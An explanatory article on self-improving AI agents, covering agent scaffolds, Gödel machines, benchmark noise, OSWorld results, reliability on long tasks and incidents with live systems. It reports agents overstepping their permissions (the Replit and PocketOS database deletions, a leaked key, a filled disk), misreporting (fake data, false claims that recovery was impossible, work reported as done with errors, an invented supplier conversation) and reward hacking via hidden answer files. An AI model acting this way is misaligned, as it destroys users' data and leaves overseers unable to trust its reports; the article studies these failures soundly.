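# Autonomous self-improving AI agents in software use, games and science: what has been demonstrated and what remains unreliable

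## What an agent is and what it can change about itself

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by acting, observing the outcome and acting again. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. Companies and researchers use agents to operate computers, write software, play games and carry out scientific work, sometimes for hours without human intervention. Some agents also rewrite their own instructions, add tools or edit the program that runs them, and keep the changes that seem to help. Any change an agent makes to itself is called self-modification, but it counts as self-improvement only if it lasts and raises the agent's later performance.

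### The agent loop

An agent is a language model running in a loop inside ordinary software. The model takes in text, and often images, and returns text. It cannot open a file or press a button, so the software does that. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and gives the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the scaffold and divides it into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

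Suppose a user asks an agent for the total still owed on thirty invoices in a folder. The scaffold first assembles the model's input, called the observation, from standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools, one of which runs commands on the computer. The model returns its decision as text, in this case a command to list the folder's contents. The scaffold runs the command, which is the action, and adds the resulting thirty file names to the input for the next call. On the second pass, the model writes a short script to add up the amounts, but the script stops with an error because several invoices use a comma where the others use a decimal point. The scaffold sends the error message back to the model. On the third pass, the model corrects the script, which then produces a total. The model gives its answer and signals that it has finished, and the scaffold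 ends the run.

The model retains nothing between these calls, so the scaffold has to supply the history again each time. On a long task, the scaffold must also select what to leave out, because a model can process only a limited amount of input at once. Two agents that share a model but have different scaffolds can therefore behave quite differently.

### Five things an agent can change

The shallowest change is to the agent's notes within a run. After the script fails, the agent can write down that some invoices use decimal commas and use that note in the remaining steps. The note disappears when the run ends, so Ren and colleagues exclude such short-lived state from their definition of self-improvement.

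An agent can also change its prompts, skills and stored memory, which carry over to later tasks. It might save the remark about commas in a file that the scaffold loads at the start of every run, or keep the corrected script as a skill, a routine it can call again. Voyager, an early agent that played the video game Minecraft, wrote, tested and stored small programs for things it had learned to do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes Voyager's self-improvement as bounded because its library of programs grew but the model didn't change.

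At a still deeper level, the agent can edit the scaffold's full code, which is the program that runs it. It could build a dedicated invoice reader, add a second check before it sends any answer, or change how the scaffold shortens a long history. A bad edit to this code can stop the agent from working at all.

An agent may also be able to change the procedure that produces its changes. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call this procedure the improver. It proposes, evaluates, selects and applies modifications. A simple improver might pick one failed task each night, ask the model for the cause and request a single edit. If the agent can rewrite this routine, it might start to look for failures that recur across many tasks, or record which kinds of edit have helped.

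Finally, a system can change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts in its neural network. The invoice agent could train the model on records of its successful runs. Ren and colleagues describe such updates as slower and more expensive than scaffold changes, but as more stable, and as affecting everything the agent does. Scaffold changes are also easier to undo.

The order is only rough. A system can retrain its weights by a fixed recipe without changing its improver, and Liu and colleagues put the improver, rather than the weights, at the far end of their scale.

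Most published systems that rewrite their own prompts or code keep the model frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the agent works or improves. Training is expensive, and the companies that own the strongest models generally do not release the weights. Research on self-improvement as a whole is more evenly divided. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) counted 393 papers in a sample of 1,250 about systems that improve during use, a few of which adjust weights, and 340 about systems that improve through a separate training phase.

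### From proofs to tests

The idea of self-improving AI is much older than language models. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, which could then design better ones still. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the argument concerns a feedback process in technology, so it does not require a single program that rewrites itself and would also apply to a laboratory in which people and AI agents together build each new generation of AI.

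Good offered no mechanism, but Schmidhuber (2003) designed one on paper in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with a program for its task, possibly a poor one, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that formally describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known of its environment, and the reward it should maximise over its lifetime. The proof searcher tests candidate rewrites paired with candidate proofs. It executes a rewrite only after proving that switching now brings higher expected reward than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of continuing to search and finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes is the best choice open to the machine, given its axioms and resources. The rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

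Schmidhuber acknowledged that, even with unlimited computing power, the machine must pass over useful improvements that it cannot prove are useful. This follows from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine must also pass over improvements whose proofs would take too much time or memory. Today's agents face an earlier obstacle because nobody can write the axioms that such proofs require. The effect of adding a sentence to a prompt depends on billions of weights and on the tasks users bring, and no theory predicts it well enough to support a proof.

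These limits did not trouble Schmidhuber much, because he thought humans cannot do much with an unprovable improvement either. But software engineers regularly make improvements without proofs. They try a change, run tests and keep it if the tests pass. Self-improving agents now use a similar method. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the Gödel machine impractical in real-world settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent named after it, rewrites its own code and scores each new version on programming tasks instead of proving anything about it.

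Test scores are partly luck, so a system that tries many changes and keeps those that score best can appear to improve when it has not. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculated what happens when a system tries 99 changes, none of which makes a real difference, and accepts a change whenever its score beats the current best. If the noise in the scores is independent and normally distributed, the system accepts about four changes on average, and its score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. If that standard deviation is three percentage points, the apparent gain is seven or eight points. Real systems do not fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows why gains should be checked on held-out tasks, which are kept out of the improvement process and used only for that check. A task stops being held out as soon as someone uses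 it to choose between versions or to tune a setting.

Reward hacking is a different problem, in which an agent raises its measured score without doing the work that the score stands for. If a script marks the invoice agent by comparing its answer with a total in a hidden file, the agent can score perfectly by finding the file and copying the number. Testing the agent on new tasks will not expose reward hacking if those tasks come with the same kind of file, or if a faulty judge marks both the practice tasks and the held-out ones. In one experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng discuss, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy, measured against hidden correct answers, did not change.

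### Three claims about improvement

A higher score on a sound held-out test supports the claim that the system improved. Two further claims are often made alongside it, and each needs its own evidence.

A system that modifies itself may improve for reasons other than its own changes. People may have repaired bugs or switched to a newer model. The extra computation might also have produced the same gain without self-modification, for instance if the original agent had made many attempts at each task and kept the best. A fair comparison therefore gives the unmodified agent the same amount of computation and the same human help.

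The other claim is that the system became better at improving, which is what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement and is closest to Good's argument. Progress that speeds up from round to round does not establish this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two versions of an agent that both score zero. Any improver would gain 0.1 from the first version and 0.8 from the second. A system that moves from the first to the second will seem to have learned to improve itself, although its improver made no difference. Conversely, a better improver may produce only small gains if the agent is already near the top of the scale. A swap test checks whether the improver got better by applying the earlier and later versions to the same starting agent, with the same budget, and comparing the agents they produce. A system's ability to edit its improver is not enough evidence, since the edits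 may be useless.

Few studies run this test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies that invoke recursive self-improvement and evaluate a working system. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only four compared earlier and later improvers from the same starting point with the same budget. Held-out testing was more common. Of the 90 studies that called their own systems recursively self-improving, 60% tested on tasks not used for selection. That figure is probably too high, because an AI assistant did much of the classification and the stricter human-checked sample gave 45%.

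### Reliability and long tasks

An agent can have a high average score, even when it is measured fairly, and still be unreliable. Suppose two agents each complete half of a hundred tasks, but one always completes the same fifty while the other has an even chance on every task each time it tries. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent but can't safely give any to the second. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by running each task several times, taking the share *p* of runs that succeed, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.

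Besides this kind of consistency, their definition of reliability also covers whether an agent can handle small changes in wording or a tool that times out, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much damage its failures do. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose. They keep damage out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still score well on average.

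Small error rates matter most in long-horizon tasks, which need hundreds of dependent actions or hours of work. The simplest model of such a task assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing *t* steps is then *pᵗ*. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 30-step task about 74% of the time. It completes a 318-step task, the average length for Claude Opus 4.7 on the desktop-computer benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), about 4% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the 318 steps about 73% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the longest task an agent completes with probability *s* has roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so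 an improvement that barely changes the score on a short test can make tasks ten times as long feasible.

Real agents differ from this model mainly because they can notice and repair errors. The invoice agent's first script failed, which added only one step. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an error unrepaired, and its chance of finishing the 318 steps rises from 4% to 73%. But to repair an error, an agent needs a signal that something has gone wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, reports that models do not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. If the script had misread the commas and printed a plausible total, the agent would have seen no error message.

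Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best model answering without intermediate reasoning had completed fewer than half of its runs correctly. The more wrong totals the experimenters planted in earlier turns, the lower the accuracy was at turn 100. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect.

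Researchers still disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls over the course of a real task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the risk is constant for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The evaluation group METR had found them to be only a sixth to a quarter as long in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data later persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate, as he explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord added that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty for the length of task an agent can complete 99% of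 the time.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that such data cannot establish that the risk of failure declines during a task. If some tasks are harder than others, and each has its own constant failure rate, the combined curve looks just like one in which the risk declines. Zhao also tested two models directly, on a synthetic task whose individual steps a program could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps, and the longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the drop. A per-step success rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too high even for the first steps of a long one.

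## Operating a desktop computer: OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

A computer-use agent operates office programs as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard, so it can work in an old company portal that other software can't connect to. Most leading AI companies report their models' scores on XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, a test that researchers at the University of Hong Kong and three other institutions released in 2024. Its tasks typically take a person about two minutes, and the best agents now outscore the people who tried them. Tasks in the lab's OSWorld 2.0 typically take a person more than an hour and a half, and the best agents still complete fewer than half of them.

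### Screenshots, clicks and checks

The loop is the same as for the agent that added up invoices, except that the model now works mainly from screenshots. The model returns an action, such as a click at a point on the screen, then the scaffold carries it out and sends back a new screenshot. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a short guide to the test, lists the basic actions as clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging and waiting. Some agents also receive a structured list of the buttons and text fields on the screen, and some can write and run code.

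One OSWorld task is to set the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. An agent might drag the mouse across the two paragraphs and check the next screenshot to see whether it selected the right text. It would then open the formatting menu, choose double spacing and save the file. The agents of 2024 struggled mainly with knowing which menu holds a setting and with clicking in the right place.

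OSWorld runs every task on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can restore to the same starting state. A setup file prepares the machine, for instance by opening a document. After the agent stops, a script fetches the relevant files or settings and runs a checking function on them. For a line-spacing task, the function reads the document's line spacing. It checks only the final state, so an agent can earn credit by any method that works. XLANG Lab wrote 134 such functions for 369 tasks.

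### From 12% to 90%

In the first tests, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 person-hours checking the tasks before releasing them, but its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that users pointed out about 300 more faults over the next 15 months. Some arose because tasks depended on live websites, which blocked automated visitors or changed their layout. Speedtest.net removed an export function that one task needed. Other tasks had correct answers that the lab had not foreseen. In the line-spacing task, an agent can correctly change the empty line between the two paragraphs or leave it alone. The lab had also marked changing the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible, but agents found an extension that did it.

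About ten people spent two months repairing OSWorld, and XLANG Lab released the result as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. They mostly changed the checking functions rather than the tasks, so that scores would stay roughly comparable. The lab also began to run other developers' agents on its own platform. Until then, everyone had tested in their own set-up, and some had altered tasks to get higher scores. Official results now come from the lab's runs, though companies still publish their own.

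The official list separates general models, which can also chat or write code, from systems that combine several parts. In a typical multi-part system, one model plans and another finds where to click. In the summer of 2025, the best multi-part system completed 60.8% of the tasks, and the best general model completed 43.9%.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, shows how quickly both kinds improved. Agent S3, a multi-part system, narrowly passed the human score in December 2025 with 72.6%, but it made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. An earlier version had scored 69.9% with ten attempts and 62.6% with one. General models passed the human score in 2026. OpenAI announced 75.0% for GPT-5.4, according to DevStyleR, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% in an official run in April. By August, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0%, Claude Opus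 5 83.4%, and a multi-part system from the Chinese company Intelligence Indeed 90.2%.

The lead of multi-part systems had therefore shrunk from 17 points to four. The remaining four points may come from the Intelligence Indeed system's ability to run code rather than from its extra parts, since the two Claude models worked only through the screen.

Companies' own figures are close to the official ones where both exist. R&D World (2026) collected several from launch documents, including 85.0% for Fable 5, one point below its official score. Differences of two or three points mean little because nearly every official result comes from a single run, and Holo3, a specialised model that the lab ran twice, had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The comparison with people is rough because the human score dates from before the repairs. Faulty checks may have marked some of people's correct work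 as wrong, as they did with agents' work.

### Jobs of an hour or more

In a talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, its lead author Mengqi Yuan called the first OSWorld nearly saturated, although agents were still far from perfect at real work. The lab released the new version in June 2026. Its 108 workflows take people a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as tasks in the first version. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps, each a single tool call such as a click or a command, compared with about 30 on the first OSWorld.

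The tasks are more than a series of short ones. In one, the agent has to file a travel expense claim by following a PDF guide, picking the right amount from several on a receipt, matching receipts with bank charges and finding an employee number in an earlier claim. While it works, an email arrives that changes one of the figures. If the documents contradict each other, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another model with a fixed set of facts. The lab built its own versions of 31 websites, including mail, banking and team chat, so that the tasks no longer depend on live sites.

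Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and code checks most of them against the final state of the machine. A model answers yes-or-no questions about things that code cannot easily judge, such as whether an email suits the occasion. Those answers make up 11.5% of the total score.

The checkpoints produce two scores. Suppose an expense claim has ten equally weighted checkpoints, such as the right employee number, the right total and a receipt for each hotel night. An agent that attaches one wrong receipt and gets everything else right has a partial score of 90%, but it has not completed the task. If it makes one such mistake in every claim, its partial score is 90% and its full completion rate is zero. Another agent might do six claims in ten perfectly and get nothing right in the other four, which would give it 60% on both measures. The first agent is more useful to someone who checks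 every claim, and the second to someone who can tell which claims to give it. (Real checkpoints carry different weights, so a single mistake can cost more or less than a tenth.)

The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%.

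Newer models do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the highest published scores, with a partial score of 77.9% and full completion of 41.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access. Steel.dev, a website that tracks agent tests, lists further results.

| Model | Source and conditions | Partial score | Full completion |
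|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | *OSWorld 2.0*, June 2026 tasks | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *OSWorld 2.0*, June 2026 tasks | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWorld 2.0*, June 2026 tasks | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Steel.dev, run by Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Steel.dev, run by Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Steel.dev, run by Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
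| Gemini 4 Argon | Steel.dev, run by Google, offline tasks | 69.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline tasks | 72.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, August tasks with extra fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, August tasks with extra fixes | 77.9% | 41.7% |

These figures are not enough to rank the newest models. Anthropic ran its tests on the lab's August tasks with further corrections, some of which it had proposed. Opus 5 scored 75.4% on this set, but Anthropic had earlier reported 70.6% for the same model, and Snorkel AI, which helped to create the test, measured 68.3%. The choice of task files and settings can therefore change a score by as much as the five-point gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Such differences cannot fully explain the progress since June, because even in Snorkel AI's run, Opus 5 completed 1.5 times as many tasks as Opus 4.8 had.

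We can also use the two scores to calculate how far the agents get on tasks they fail. Each completed task contributes full marks to the partial score, so the rest of that score comes from unfinished tasks. By this calculation, Opus 4.8 earned on average 43% of the credit on the tasks it did not complete, and Fable 5.1 earned 62%.

### How agents fail on long tasks

The lab studied runs by the models it had tested in June, chiefly GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and found that they failed mainly because they lost track of the job as a whole. They could click and write code well enough. The step limit was not the main cause either, at least for GPT-5.5. Raising it from 150 steps to 500 increased the model's partial score only from 46.7% to 49.5% and did not increase its full completion rate, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

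The agents often lost track of constraints they had already read. In the expense task, Opus 4.7 collected most of the evidence but submitted a claim with errors in the daily allowances and attachments. Yuan attributed such errors to memory loss, as when an agent reads a number early on and no longer has it at step 300. GPT-5.5 tended to edit files directly instead of using the program's interface, which is fast but can break rules that the program would have enforced. In a purchase-order task, it overwrote a protected row of a spreadsheet instead of adding the approved purchases.

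The same purchase-order task shows how agents miss information that arrives while they work. While the agent is working on one request, a chat message replaces an earlier rule, and another message then changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed one of the approvals. Agents tended to pay little attention to the chat and seldom revisited their decisions.

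When information was missing altogether, agents often guessed or carried on without it. In one task, the agent must fill in an application for a US exchange-visitor visa, but the user's files lack some of the required financial evidence, which the agent can get by asking the simulated user. Weaker agents submitted the application incomplete.

Agents also often did not check their work. In the expense task, an agent could read the rules, compare the bank charges and submit the claim without noticing that fields were wrong or documents were missing. In another task, agents used a design program to build a metal bracket from an engineering drawing, and the result looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. Every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from errors and repairing them, although repair can determine whether an agent finishes tasks this long.

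Another weakness of the loop is that the agent can't see the screen change while it reasons. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up window moves around the screen. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Yuan compared this to a person who closes their eyes to think and opens them only to act. Reasoning for longer makes the problem worse because the screen has more time to change.

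Success fell steeply with task length. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models the lab compared completed any that take more than 163 minutes. However, 44% of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour were also hard for the agents, partly because some involve moving windows or checking an edited image by eye. Judging by the percentages, this group had only nine tasks, so it is a weak guide to short tasks in general.

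Some agents caused harm while pursuing their goal. One uploaded a software project with a secret access key that it should have left out. Another saw that only 398 megabytes of disk space remained, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 runs, for example by extracting a web page's internal data. A virtual machine can be restored afterwards, but a live system may not be recoverable. Newer models appear to be more careful. On OpenAI's internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the failure rate fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

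### What the scores say about unattended office work

Agents can now do most short, well-defined office tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint that agents had to do from screenshots alone. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. The top models scored two or three points higher, at a half to a third of the cost, when the testers gave them code tools instead of a browser.

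Most of the remaining errors occurred because the agents misread values on the screen, and they usually reported the work as done anyway. A user who leaves an agent unattended and relies on its report will miss these errors, even if they are rare.

Whether delegating a longer task saves time depends on how long the result takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person 96 minutes, the OSWorld 2.0 median, and an agent completes it 41.7% of the time. If the person has to redo every failed task from the beginning, delegating saves time on average only when checking takes less than 40 minutes. That limit is higher if the person can build on the agent's unfinished work, and lower if the check misses errors.

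Some evidence suggests that agents fail fairly consistently on the same tasks. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 three times on Toolathlon, a test of 108 office, shopping and data tasks in which agents call programs directly. The model succeeded every time on 73.1% of the tasks and at least once on 81.5%, so its result varied on about one task in twelve. A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every week can therefore use past results to predict failures, but they are less help with one-off tasks.

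*OSWorld-Human* (2025), the first detailed study of how long computer-use agents take, argued that they were too slow to be practical for interactive or urgent work, and that researchers had focused too much on accuracy. Since then, agents have learned to send several actions at once. Opus 4.8 made 482 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0 but looked at the screen only about 103 times. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75, both less than the human median for the full set. Delay is still a problem when a person is waiting or the screen keeps changing, but less so for a job that runs overnight.

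Costs are falling as well. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per completed task. Simular, a company that helped create the test, reports $15.70 per attempt for its agent Sai, which completed 28% of the tasks. That works out at about $56 per completed task. Agents can also waste money after finishing the work. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test with an average of nine dependent subgoals per task, found that Claude Opus 5 kept taking irrelevant actions after meeting every subgoal, sometimes for more than 50 steps.

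Scores on these tests do not directly predict how often an agent would succeed in a particular office. The lab's trained annotators wrote about 90% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, often after learning the software from tutorials, and the test leaves out the specialist programs used in medicine, law and finance. The lab has published the tasks, the websites' code and sample runs, which lets others check the results but also lets developers practise on the test. *OSWorld 2.0* warns that agents may learn to exploit quirks of its websites. A company could get a better estimate by trying an agent on a sample of its own past jobs and having people check the finished work as well as the agent's report.

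## Agents with access to live systems: a deleted database and a shop run by Claude

OSWorld's testers can reset a virtual machine after an agent fills its disk or overwrites the wrong row. Companies also connect agents to live systems, which hold customers' current records or spend real money. The damage from a mistake there depends on the agent's permissions and whether anyone can undo it.

### The Replit deletion

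Replit runs a website where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the app and the database were both on Replit, and Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days.

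The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin disclosed the loss in a series of posts on X on 18 July.

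SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". It also acknowledged that it had been told to show all proposed changes before making them. Such statements are weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model writes them afterwards from the record of the run and has no separate memory of choosing the command.

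The agent also produced fake user data and reports, and told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. SFist calls this an attempted cover-up. The false statement about recovery may have been an error, since a model that hasn't checked a platform's documentation can be wrong about its features. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reverses database changes. Lemkin eventually ignored the agent's advice, ran the rollback and got the data back, as the blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts.

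Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, refunded Lemkin and promised to keep the agent away from live systems, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists database separation and safer rollbacks among the fixes. If an agent works on a separate development database, the same command destroys only test data.

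### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage their bookings. The case is unusually well documented because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published detailed accounts.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. When some login credentials did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion command. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

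PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to the whole account. The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Afterwards, the agent cited this rule and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database.

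The two accounts disagree about how much protection Railway had offered. Crane wrote that Railway kept its backups on the same volume as the data and that customers could not limit what a token could do. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps copies off site and that narrower tokens existed, though he conceded that its website had not made the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have helped. According to The Daily WTF, a website about programming blunders, even the narrowest kind could do anything within one environment, so a token for managing live web addresses could also delete live data.

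### Errors, permissions, confirmations and backups

Both deletions began with an error by the model. Replit's agent violated an explicit instruction, and the PocketOS agent acted on a guess it could have checked. But the errors did so much damage only because of how people had set up the systems around the models.

Both agents had more access than their work required. Replit's agent could change live data while helping to develop an app, and the PocketOS agent could use a token that gave access to the entire account. Their instructions did not reduce this access, and a model may fail to follow a freeze or a rule in its prompt. A database set to reject the agent's commands would block them whatever the model decided.

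Neither system required a person to approve the command. Crane argued that Railway should have required a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself. A commenter on Hacker News objected that programs call an interface like Railway's directly, so there is nowhere to type a confirmation. The commenter said the check belongs in the tool that sends the command, and preferred delayed deletion. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the incident the company extended the delay to commands sent by programs. The delay works even if an agent bypasses the usual tools, as this one did.

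Usable copies of the data existed in both cases, but the customers did not know it. Other users have lost data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system in July 2026 and destroyed a database, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that months of work were lost after someone gave an agent access to a production server.

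An experiment supports the view that the surrounding software matters a great deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 500 harmless requests that offered some opportunity to overstep. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains temporary files and the only copy of some live passwords. A careful agent would delete the temporary files and ask about the rest, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

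Across all the requests, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, but in only 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a scaffold that asks before continuing. Rates in Claude Code also varied by model, from 11.8% to 27.7% across three models. OpenHands completed slightly more of the requested work, about 75% compared with 70%, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. The overstepping rates are probably somewhat too high, because when a person checked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged were acceptable.

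Stating what the user had authorised also helped. In a smaller set of 76 tasks, removing that statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for each of three models. When Qu and colleagues checked one model on more varied tasks, the effect shrank to 2.6 points.

Users may not notice when an agent oversteps, because it can still finish the job. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks while appearing to complete them. The agents that skipped verification in OSWorld 2.0 left errors in the requested work, but to catch changes to unrelated files, the user would have to check everything else as well.

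### Claude as a shopkeeper

Limiting an agent's access helps less when the agent needs that access to do its job and uses it badly. In 2025, Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, sold goods from a small refrigerator and some baskets, with an iPad for self-checkout. The agent had to choose the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. According to Simon Willison's *Project Vend*, it could take notes, search the web and talk to customers on Slack.

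Claudius lost money. Its customers, who were Anthropic employees, talked it into selling goods at a substantial loss, particularly tungsten cubes. It also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Ground News' *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge* adds that Claudius invented a conversation with a supplier and promised to deliver products in person. These errors cost little because the shop was small.

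Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025. The shop had become profitable after the company introduced newer models, better software and more bureaucracy, according to The Decoder. Discounts fell by about 80% after the company added a "CEO layer" above the shopkeeper, according to Anthropic figures relayed by the website CalcSnippets. The same source gives one day's revenue as $408.75, about twice the target, but says the shop had made only $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

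Because Anthropic changed several things between the phases, the profit does not show how much the model itself improved. The agent could still fall for manipulation and make legal errors, and Anthropic concluded that it needed a lot of human support.

### Whether reliability keeps up with capability

We cannot work out how often agents fail from incidents and a single shop. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways and, in separate runs, gave tools a 20% chance of failing. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one with 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the other with 26 customer-service tasks in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

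The agents generally coped well when tools failed but were more sensitive to how tasks were worded. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, accuracy on reworded tasks ranged from 76% to 96% of accuracy on the originals. Many agents also gave different results when they repeated a task. GPT-5.5 was right 62.8% of the time on one benchmark and 79.5% on the other, with consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84 out of 1. These scores also measure whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.

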